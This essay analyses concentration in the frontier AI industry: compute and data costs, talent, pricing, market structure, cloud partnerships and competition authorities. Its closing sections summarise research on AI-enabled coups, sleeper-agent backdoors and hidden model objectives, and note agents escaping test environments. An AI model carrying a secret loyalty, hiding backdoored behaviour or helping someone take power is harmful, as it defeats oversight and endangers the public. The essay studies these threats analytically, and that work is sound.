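The cost of training frontier models is rising quickly. Korinek and Vipra report that the compute used in these models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years. Spending grew more slowly, about threefold a year, because chips became cheaper. The compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. If the cost of the largest training run tripled every year after that, it would be about $3.5 billion in 2026 and would reach $1 trillion in 2031 or 2032. Korinek and Vipra expect the growth to slow before training takes up a large part of the economy.

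The final training run is also only part of the cost, because a developer first has to try out many designs. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, most of it on experiments rather than the final training of released models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That figure covers serving customers as well as research.

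### How universities fell behind

Academic researchers built many of the early neural networks on ordinary laboratory computers. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes more than 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025 to industry. The previous edition put industry's share of notable models at nearly 90% in 2024, up from about 60% in 2023. The lists behind these figures select models for reasons such as high training cost or many citations. Citations take time to build up, so the lists may under-represent recent academic work, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

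Princeton announced in 2024 that it was buying 300 H100 chips, an unusually large purchase for a university. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of more than 5,000 times as many. Princeton's new chips would need about 18 years, all working on a single training run, to match the compute that Epoch estimates was used to train GPT-5.

Most academics have far less than that. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions and found that they typically had between one and eight processors for a project. Through careful engineering, the team also repeated the training of Pythia-1B, a small open model, on four processors in 18 days, using a third of the original processor time. Researchers with these resources can study how small models learn, but not abilities that appear only in models thousands of times larger.

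Epoch reports that renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30% more by May 2026 than at the start of the year, and names OpenAI's and Anthropic's purchases as the most likely cause. A university with a fixed grant can therefore rent less computing.

Universities still produce more of the most highly cited AI research than companies do, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index. But universities can no longer build frontier models, so they cannot check many of the companies' claims by experiment.

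### Does anyone own the data?

Anyone with storage and bandwidth can get most of the text that language models learn from. The non-profit Common Crawl has copied billions of web pages and gives them away. In 2024 Hugging Face published FineWeb, a cleaned selection of these pages with about 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. A newcomer can therefore start with much the same public text as Google.

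This shared supply of text is becoming less useful for two reasons. The first is that developers are using it up. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated that the internet held about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, though that total included text written by other models.

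Publishers have also begun to block the programs that collect text. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites in one sample blocked OpenAI's programs. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the sites behind C4, a widely used public dataset. Within about a year, sites supplying 5% of its text had barred AI developers completely. Among the most important and best-maintained sources, the figure was more than 28%.

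Such blocks are requests that a program can ignore, but they matter to companies that fear lawsuits. They also favour developers that collected their data early. A developer that copied a newspaper's archive in 2020 can keep using it unless a court objects, while a newcomer has to ask for permission. Old Common Crawl files reduce this advantage for older text but don't contain this year's news.

Frontier companies can easily pay to license data they are no longer allowed to take, but the fees are a serious barrier for organisations with less money. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year. For OpenAI, $50 million a year is 0.1% of its 2026 compute budget, while for a university it could be more than the entire budget for AI research.

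Some data is not for sale. Google has YouTube and its search records, Meta has Facebook and Instagram, and xAI has the posts on X. Chatbot companies have records of what users ask, which answers they reject and what corrections they make. These records have become more useful now that models carry out long tasks, because a programmer's corrections show where the model went wrong.

*Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* (Marty and Warin, 2025) argues that data and compute have become the decisive assets, ahead of talent or clever designs, and that ten times as much of either can bring disproportionate improvements. Published measurements suggest that the improvements from more data are less than proportional. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula in which the part of a model's error that comes from limited data is proportional to *D*^−0.28,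 where *D* is the number of training tokens. Ten times the data cuts that part to 10^−0.28, or about 52%, of its previous value, and halving it again takes roughly another tenfold increase.

Diminishing returns to data help firms that are behind. Suppose one firm has 100 units of data and another has 10. Under Hoffmann's formula, doubling its data would cut either firm's data-related error by 18%, but the first firm needs 100 more units to double and the second only 10. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who shows that learning from users can favour the firm that is behind if returns fall quickly enough. Hoffmann's formula concerns ordinary text, so it is only an analogy for users' corrections, which may be more valuable per token.

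There is some direct evidence that such records help. The coding tool Cursor suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the company retrains the underlying model on which suggestions people accept. In September 2025 it reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The company was reporting on its own product, and the improvement was for one narrow task. Training on feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and said that an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

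The industry's history is stronger evidence against a lasting advantage from data. Google and Meta had far more private data than OpenAI in 2022, but the rise of large language models caught Google by surprise. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier without access to American companies' user records. Korinek and Vipra conclude that user data is not the main source of quality improvements. Marty and Warin themselves discuss critics who think open data, synthetic data and better algorithms can make up for what newcomers lack.

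Synthetic data, which a model or simulation generates, also shifts the advantage toward developers with more computing power. For example, a developer can have a model attempt a million programming problems and keep the solutions that pass a test. This needs few human examples but a great deal of computing, so a shortage of text gives developers another reason to own chips.

Data is most likely to give a lasting advantage in specialised products. A manufacturer's maintenance records can make a model much more useful in its own factories, and no AI company can collect them from the web. But the manufacturer owns those records. Thousands of ordinary businesses hold similar data, and they can use it with any model they choose, including an open one.

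### Who employs the researchers?

The share of new AI PhDs who went to work in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, according to research cited by Korinek and Vipra. No comparable measure exists of how many of the best researchers work at a handful of firms, partly because there is no agreement on who the best researchers are.

It is clearer why AI talent concentrates in a few firms than how much of it they hold. Researchers want good colleagues and the means to test their ideas, so companies use access to chips to recruit them. Training a skilled researcher takes years, so a sudden rise in demand mostly raises pay. Professors who leave for companies also stop teaching the next group of students.

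Pay rose sharply in 2025, when Meta set up a new laboratory to catch up with its competitors. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had been offered that much. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted a package worth about $250 million over four years. Epoch reports that Mark Zuckerberg delivered soup to some of the people he was trying to recruit and promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute".

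These sums make more sense next to the computing budgets. A researcher who finds a way to cut compute spending by 1% saves $500 million at a company that spends $50 billion, but only $500,000 at one that spends $50 million. A hundred people at $25 million a year each would cost Meta $2.5 billion, less than 2% of its planned capital spending for 2026. The firms with the most compute can therefore outbid everyone else for researchers and still gain from hiring them.

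A company can also hire most of a smaller firm's staff at once. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff, and paid the startup $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Competition authorities looked into the Inflection deal because it achieved much of what a takeover would have.

But firms can't own people as they own chips. The venture capital company SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Such moves keep talent within the leading group but stop any one firm from holding on to it.

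Some of those who leave start new laboratories. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in April 2025, before it had a product. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Yann LeCun left Meta after more than a decade and founded AMI Labs, which raised about a billion dollars in 2026.

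A famous researcher can evidently raise a billion dollars, but that is about a week's compute budget for OpenAI.

Keeping staff is difficult too. Thinking Machines lost co-founder Andrew Tulloch to Meta within months of raising its money. Two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI in January 2026.

China has a separate supply of researchers. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of people named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. American salaries had little influence on these researchers, which helps explain why the concentration of talent in California has not kept competent followers from emerging elsewhere.

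### Why size lowers costs

Korinek and Vipra divide the costs of a model into three parts. Training it is a large fixed cost, which the developer pays before selling anything. Adapting it to a particular use is a smaller fixed cost. Serving customers is a running cost, which grows with use. Leaving out the middle part, the average cost of a unit of output is

average cost = fixed cost ÷ output + running cost per unit.

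Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving a million tokens costs $1. If a developer sells 10^15 tokens, its training cost comes to $1 per million tokens, so its average cost is $2 per million. If another developer sells 10^14 tokens, its training cost comes to $10 per million, so its average cost is $11. Even if the two have equally good models and engineers, the smaller one loses money at any price below $11 per million tokens.

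The advantage depends on how the two kinds of cost compare. The table gives the average cost per million tokens in three cases.

| Tokens sold | $1 billion to train, $1 to serve | $10 billion to train, $1 to serve | $1 billion to train, $10 to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | $11 | $101 | $20 |
| 10^15 | $2 | $11 | $11 |
| 10^16 | $1.10 | $2 | $10.10 |

When training becomes ten times as expensive, a developer has to sell ten times as much to keep its average cost at $2. Size matters less when serving is the expensive part. A developer that sells 10^14 tokens then has less than twice the average cost of one that sells 10^15, rather than more than five times the cost. Models that reason at length use more computing for each answer, which raises serving costs and so makes size matter less. A company that only hosts an open-weight model pays none of the original training cost, so it can keep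 its average cost low even if it is small.

The same model can write code, plan holidays and summarise contracts, so its developer can spread the training cost over many markets. Economists call this an economy of scope. A company that builds a model only for lawyers has fewer customers to cover its training cost.

Rising fixed costs limit how many developers can survive. Suppose customers pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each frontier developer has fixed costs of $3 billion a year. The market can support at most ten developers. If fixed costs triple while that margin doubles to $60 billion, it can support six. If the margin quadruples instead, it can support thirteen. Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that either could happen.

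Epoch reports that annualised revenue at Anthropic, one of the leading developers, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while its compute bill was expected to double from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. The added revenue makes it easier for Anthropic to pay for its next model, but it does not show that the market has room for more developers, because a company without such sales faces the same rising costs.

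### How the inputs reinforce one another

Compute attracts researchers, and researchers get more out of each chip. Better models bring in customers, whose payments buy more compute and whose corrections provide some useful data. Korinek and Vipra add an intelligence feedback loop, their name for the recursive self-improvement that Amodei says has begun. This loop could become the most important, because competitors can rent chips and hire staff but can't use an unreleased model.

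Investments link companies that control different inputs. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, divides the industry into five layers: computing hardware, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The large American firms in the study were active in two layers on average in the early 2000s and are now active in three or four. In the latest period, they took part in nearly 70% of deals involving companies that make AI models. A cloud company that invests in a laboratory often gets much of the money back as rent for its data centres and gains influence over a possible competitor.

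In 2024 Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to cripple OpenAI. This danger has receded because OpenAI has since signed agreements with Google and Amazon, among others. OpenAI still depends on large cloud companies, but it can make them compete for its business.

Chips alone don't keep a company ahead. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic had more demand for its models than compute to serve them, and xAI could evidently earn more by renting out those chips than by using them. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, and was still spending heavily to catch up. Anthropic reached the frontier with almost no chips of its own, because its staff built models that customers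 and investors wanted to pay for.

The cycle also depends on outside money, because the largest firms now spend more than their operations bring in. In November, 52% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their own AI budgets, but they answered between May and July, before the autumn fall in share prices.

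A shortage of capital would not necessarily spread control more widely. It would slow chip purchases, which would ease prices somewhat for universities and smaller firms. But Google and Microsoft could draw on profits from their older businesses, whereas a young laboratory that failed to raise its next few billion dollars would probably have to sell itself or its staff to one of them. Frost and colleagues cite research on innovative industries, in which many firms first compete fiercely, then most leave and the survivors hold more of the market.

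## Do the largest firms face real competition?

Up to the middle of 2026, new developers entered the market for AI models, prices per token fell, and no model stayed the best for long. If control of chips and data centres had given a few firms control of this market, they could have kept newcomers out, charged high prices and improved their models slowly. But the markets for chips and cloud computing are far more concentrated than the market for models, and the big cloud companies own stakes in the developers that buy from them.

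### More developers and lower prices

The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks competition using an "economic frontier" of language models. A model is on this frontier if no cheaper model is at least as good. The OECD measures quality with a weighted index of benchmarks, and price by what customers pay per token to use the model online.

Suppose model A scores 80 and costs $10 per million tokens, model B scores 70 and costs $2, and model C scores 65 and costs $3. A and B are on the economic frontier, but C is not, because B scores higher and costs less. A developer can therefore reach the frontier with either one of the most capable models or a modest model at a low price.

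The number of developers on the economic frontier rose from two to eight in three years. They include large technology companies and younger AI specialists, nearly all from the United States and China. Most models stay on the frontier for only a few months. The number of language-model developers in the OECD's data rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453.

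Over the same 27 months, the OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80%, or roughly half each year. The index adjusts for quality, so a better model at the same price counts as a price cut. Customers' bills may not have fallen, because AI agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price per token falls by 80% and a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

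Falling prices are also weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because developers' costs were falling too, and even a monopolist passes on part of a saving. Suppose a monopolist spends $10 to serve a million tokens, and its sales decline steadily as it raises the price, reaching zero at $30. Its most profitable price is halfway between its cost and $30, so if its cost fell to $1, it would cut the price from $20 to $15.50. Close competitors would push the price down from about $10 to about $1. A fall of 80% looks more like competition, but under other assumptions about demand a monopolist would pass on more of the saving. Developers' profit margins would help settle the question, but few developers publish them.

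The price of renting an AI chip, by contrast, rose by about 30% in the first five months of 2026. Compute suppliers were evidently in a stronger position than model suppliers.

### How often the leader changes

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. According to Epoch AI, 17 models led the index between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

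The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands" 17 times, but often one OpenAI model overtook another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before the company's o1 replaced it, which kept OpenAI in the lead for 194 days in a row. On Epoch's scores, three successive OpenAI models also led from 10 June to 18 November 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead for 23 days. The last model in Epoch's count is OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro.

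The leading firm therefore changed much less often than the leading model. Developers had also begun to release new versions more often, which shortens each model's lead even if the same firm stays ahead.

But OpenAI's competitors were close behind. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. A near-equal alternative matters more to customers than which company is first, because they can switch if the leader raises its price.

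### Eight competitors or two?

The OECD still calls the market for models "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it. This can be true even with eight developers on the economic frontier, because a developer with a hundred customers adds as much to that count as one with a hundred million.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares of a market:

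HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares. Eight equal firms have 12.5% each, so the index is 8 × 12.5² = 1,250. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly gives 10,000. Squaring the shares makes large firms count for more, so adding many tiny competitors barely changes the result. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

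If the eight developers on the economic frontier had equal sales, the index would be well below that threshold. If their shares were 40, 30, 10, 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1%, it would be 2,710, nearly as high as in the example with four firms.

The OECD acknowledges that market shares in AI are hard to obtain, and any estimate is uncertain. Google and Microsoft include much of their AI revenue in the results of larger divisions. Many products include AI features at no separate price, and people who run open models on their own machines leave no sales record.

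Even with good sales figures, measured concentration would depend on which firms are counted as separate competitors. The research company IoT Analytics estimated that in 2023 OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI models and platforms and Microsoft had 30%. Counted separately, the two add 2,421 to the HHI. But Microsoft was largely selling access to OpenAI's models, and treating them as one supplier with 69% raises that contribution to 4,761.

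Market shares also depend on whether one counts use or revenue. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech in which closed models had about 80% of use but 96% of revenue. Analysts can usually find a measure to support either the view that the market is competitive or the view that it isn't.

### Could the market tip?

A market tips when a firm's lead helps it win more customers, until one or two firms have nearly all of them. The OECD says search engines and social media became concentrated this way and warns that AI could too.

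Whether a market tips towards one firm depends on how strongly size attracts customers. Suppose two firms have 60% and 40% of the market, and all customers choose again each year. If a firm's appeal grows with the square of its share, the leader gets 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 69% in the first year, 84% in the second and 96% in the third. If its appeal grows only with the square root of its share, the leader drops to 55% in the first year, and the two firms' shares keep getting closer to equal.

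Network effects, which helped a few firms dominate social media, are weak in AI. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, but someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a friend signs up. User data gives the leader some advantage, though probably a limited one, and economies of scale favour developers with many customers.

The cost of switching models could become more important. A programmer can quickly move a simple application to another model, but a business with a complicated product has to retest it with the new one. Brookings reports that when OpenAI changed how applications connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of them faced costly migrations. The OECD expects security to matter more as companies give agents access to their internal systems. A company that has approved one supplier's agents may be reluctant to approve another's, and may prefer a supplier that sells the model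 and the security software together.

The strongest force against competition could be the use of AI to develop better AI, which can widen a small lead without help from customers. This would not show up in the prices and release dates that the OECD and Epoch track until the leader's products were well ahead.

The market for models had not tipped by 2026, but a few years of fierce competition do not mean it never will. Companies often accept losses while they fight for a market they hope to dominate later. Korinek and Vipra find both fierce competition and economies of scale that may push the market towards concentration. The shake-out that Frost and colleagues describe in innovative industries may still come.

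### When a supplier owns part of its customer

Vertical integration means that one company operates at several stages of production. Google designs chips, runs a cloud service, trains Gemini and puts it into its search engine. Such a company can be more efficient because it doesn't pay another firm's profit margin at each stage and can design its chips and models to suit each other. But it may also sell essential supplies to its own competitors, which gives it the means and a motive to treat them badly.

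Frost and colleagues find that the large American technology companies that now span several layers of the industry take part in nearly 70% of deals involving companies that make models, compared with 33% of deals in applications, 32% in infrastructure and 15% in computing hardware. The large firms are therefore most involved in financing the layer where independent companies, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, have competed with them best. These percentages are not market shares, because a deal need not give an investor control.

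In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information on three partnerships of this kind. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) puts the publicly reported investments at $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. All three investors also develop their own models.

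The terms varied, but the investors received large stakes and rights to a share of revenue. Some also got exclusive rights or the right to be consulted on the developer's decisions. The developers got computing at a discount but had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud service.

This last condition makes the investment cheaper for a cloud company than for anyone else. Suppose it invests $4 billion, and the developer spends $3 billion of that on the cloud company's computing, which costs $1.5 billion to supply. The cloud company has paid a net $2.5 billion for a stake that would cost a pension fund $4 billion, so it can outbid investors that have no data centres.

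The FTC's staff identified three dangers. A cloud company might limit the computing available to competitors of the AI developer it had invested in. The developer might find it too expensive to leave, because of its contract or because it had adapted its software to the cloud company's chips. The cloud company might also use what it learned about the developer's methods, finances and customers to build competing products. Some of the companies recognised in internal documents that the cloud company might eventually buy the developer outright.

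The first two dangers look smaller than they did then. OpenAI now buys computing from several suppliers. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. xAI rents data centres to Anthropic even though the two compete, so refusing to supply a rival is not always the most profitable choice. But such agreements also give Microsoft, Amazon and Google a financial interest in Anthropic's success, and Microsoft has one in OpenAI's as well. An investor with stakes in two competitors gains less when one undercuts the other.

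The cloud companies may also get better access to models. The OECD cites Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as an example of how early access can give large partners an unfair advantage. Anthropic restricted the model for security reasons, and few small companies maintain software as widely used as its largest partners' products. Even if the restriction was justified, it can still give those partners an advantage.

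### What the competition authorities have done

The FTC's staff report did not assess whether any of the partnerships broke the law. Lina Khan, then the commission's chair, said that such partnerships could deprive start-ups of key AI inputs. Two of the five commissioners dissented in part, according to Andrew Ferguson's *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025). Ferguson replaced Khan as chair a few days later. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke wrote in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) that the report's significance under the new administration was uncertain.

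American courts have gone further. In 2024 the Justice Department won a ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. It then asked the judge to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025. That September the judge barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its Gemini app, to stop it from extending its dominance in search to chatbots.

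Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the main partnerships under merger law. It decided that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic did not qualify for investigation. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since acquired control, so that partnership did not qualify either. The European Commission had already decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. Merger law depends on a change in who controls a company, so it may not cover a supplier that gains influence through a minority stake and a long contract.

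The CMA also spent 21 months investigating cloud services. Its inquiry group found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft together took as much as 70% of British customers' spending, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. A combined share of 70% would add at least 2 × 35² = 2,450 to the HHI, before counting competitors. The group also found that technical and commercial barriers discouraged customers from switching, and that Microsoft's software licences put Amazon and Google at a disadvantage. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reports that AI had so far had little effect on cloud competition, but that the CMA expected this to change because of the cloud companies' close ties with model developers.

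The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended considering both companies for "strategic market status", which would let the authority impose binding rules on things like prices and licences. On 31 March 2026, the CMA's board chose not to open the recommended investigations for now. According to Tech Policy Press, the CMA accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on making their services work with others and on the fees customers pay to move data out of a cloud. It planned to investigate only Microsoft's business software, starting in May.

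Lawyers disagree about that decision. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, expects people to ask whether the authority is using its new powers too little. Steptoe considers the decision consistent with the CMA's preference for proportionate, negotiated solutions, and notes that cloud computing has no monopoly supplier, since Google, Oracle, IBM and Alibaba also compete. But the inquiry group's main complaint was that customers found it hard to switch, and the extra suppliers help only customers who can switch to them.

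In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the duties that the Digital Markets Act places on "gatekeepers". In December it opened a case against Meta over a policy that would keep rival AI companies from offering their chatbots through WhatsApp. Meta's own assistant would remain available there, so the policy is an example of how a firm can use an established product to protect a new one.

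Intervening early may discourage investment in a market that would have stayed competitive, but the OECD warns that waiting may let concentration become too entrenched to reverse. Up to spring 2026, the authorities mostly held off intervening in the partnerships between cloud companies and developers.

### Is concentration getting worse?

Critics often describe concentration in AI as a worsening trend, but the evidence supports this description at only one of the industry's main layers.

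The chip market is extremely concentrated, though this is not new. The OECD cites an estimate that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors in 2023, and an estimate for data-centre processors alone was higher. Google's and Amazon's own chips now give some customers an alternative, but they do little to reduce dependence on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes advanced chips for Nvidia and its competitors.

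The three largest cloud providers had 74% of the world market in 2023, according to the OECD, and roughly two-thirds according to Brookings in January 2026. The two figures may use different definitions, so they don't establish a decline. But the share of the world's AI compute owned by the five largest holders rose from 63% to 71% in less than two years. Ownership of AI data centres is therefore becoming more concentrated, even if sales of cloud services generally are not.

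Competition is hardest to judge in applications, because a coding tool, a chatbot and a medical note-taker are in different markets. Newcomers can enter many of these markets by renting a model, but Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software and search engines that people already use.

| Layer | Concentration | Is it worsening? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Extreme; Nvidia had about 90% of graphics processors in 2023 | Not shown; cloud companies' own chips may be easing it slightly | Fair on the level, poor on the trend |
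| Cloud | High; three providers have about two-thirds to three-quarters of sales | Yes for ownership of AI compute; not shown for cloud sales | Good for British sales; estimates for AI compute |
| Models | An oligopoly, with eight developers on the economic frontier | No, by number of competitors and price; unknown by market share | Good on prices and releases, poor on sales |
| Applications | Varies widely from one product to another | Unknown overall; bundling is the main danger | Poor; no overall measure |

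## Is frontier AI safer in few hands or many?

Having several strong developers protects customers from high prices, but each is another company that might build or release something dangerous. Some people therefore want to keep frontier AI in few hands, while others fear what those few would do with it. Concentration can cause several kinds of harm, and a policy that prevents one may make another more likely.

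### Four worries about concentration

The most familiar worry is that a few suppliers will charge too much and make everyone depend on them. Prices have so far fallen, but dependence is a real problem for countries without large data centres. Research that Gomes cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, where anyone can rent computing, and only 30 of these offer AI chips. Organisations elsewhere have to run small models on ordinary servers or send their data abroad. Lower prices don't solve this. A ministry that pays a tenth as much for an American model can still lose access to it overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered in June, so more developers help such a country only if they answer to different governments.

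Large firms also decide much of what AI researchers study. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger et al., 2020) found that companies' papers covered a narrower range of topics than universities' did. That year Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it, and she left the company in the dispute that followed. Brookings adds that a company that controls how other software connects to its models can steer what outside developers invent. Price competition does little about any of this, because eight firms that all build the same kind of chatbot will neglect the same questions.

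Political influence is harder to measure. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the backers of a campaign group that started with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Firms that disagree in public partly offset each other's influence, and a single dominant firm would face no such opposition. But the large firms may agree on rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, warns in *Responsibility follows control* that such rules could protect the largest laboratories without making anyone safer.

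The most serious worry is that a few people could use AI to take over a country. Doing so would require abilities that AI systems don't yet have.

### How AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that plotters have always needed help from many people, any of whom could refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament, but its officers refused and the coup soon collapsed.

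Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to become able to do the work of soldiers, hackers, planners and officials, so that someone who controls enough of them would no longer need people who might refuse. They describe three ways to gain that control. A head of state or a general could insist on AI that obeys him personally, even when he breaks the law. An insider at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into its models, which would behave normally until the insider moved to seize power. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a takeover before anyone else had comparable help.

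These routes can combine. If a secretly loyal model helps build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on, and the army may then buy systems that all answer to the same person. The plotters would not have to wait for a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the forces stayed out.

The argument that a company head acting alone could overpower a state is weakest where it assumes exclusive access to the best AI. Recent models have led the field for a median of about seven weeks, and open-weight models follow within months. A lead that short would hardly let anyone overpower a state. The argument therefore holds only if AI research speeds up a great deal at one laboratory and much less at the others. Nobody knows whether a laboratory could progress ten times as fast as its rivals for six months, but if it did, it would gain four and a half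 years' worth of progress on them.

A takeover by software alone would also lack physical force. Software can cut off electricity and telephones, but it can't occupy a parliament, and the people it cut off would still be there to resist. A takeover becomes much easier once governments give AI control of weapons, vehicles and robots, which they can still decide not to do.

The evidence for secret loyalties is better. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A loyalty that guides a model through a whole coup would be much more complicated than a reaction to a date, so it would probably be harder to build and easier to notice. In another Anthropic experiment, led by Samuel Marks, researchers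 gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Buyers who want to check a model for hidden loyalties therefore need much more access than an ordinary customer gets.

People plotting to seize a country with AI would also have to trust the system they used. A system capable of doing this for them could refuse the order or keep control of the country itself. Laboratories could not keep their own agents inside a test environment in 2026, so a plotter would be taking a large risk, though reckless people have attempted coups with worse chances of success.

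These objections are weakest when applied to an elected leader who already commands the army and the civil service. He needs only AI that follows orders a soldier or an official might refuse, not a technical lead or secret training. Ten competing AI developers would not stop him if all ten sold him such systems. Davidson and colleagues therefore want rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and several suppliers for military AI. They also want developers to share powerful abilities with more than one institution, so that no small group has sole access. These proposals would spread control among bodies that can check one another, but they don't require giving the weights to everybody.

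### The case for few developers

Few people are able to inspect a frontier laboratory. Amodei's pacing plan requires evaluators to work inside the companies. If thirty people were good enough to do this, three laboratories could have ten each, but fifteen could have only two each. With fewer laboratories, the evaluators would also have fewer sets of tools and training methods to learn.

A pact to slow down also gets harder to reach as the number of developers grows, because one company that stays out can spoil it. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of joining, three will all join 73% of the time, but fifteen will all join only 21% of the time.

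Fewer developers may also race less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team can gain speed by skimping on safety. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely, but so can letting teams know how close their rivals are. The second finding complicates the case for having few developers who are fully open with each other. Even two competitors can be enough for a dangerous race, as the nuclear arms race showed.

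The last advantage of concentration is that thieves have fewer targets. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, lists 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing employees to breaking into the building, and defending against all of them costs more than most companies can afford. But even a few developers may keep their weights in many places. Anthropic alone rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, among others. A spy who wants the best model also needs to succeed only once, and when there are few developers, it is obvious which companies to target.

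### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason to worry when many people are able to act, even if they all mean well. Several people can each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains some error. The most optimistic person acts first, so the most mistaken person may decide for everyone.

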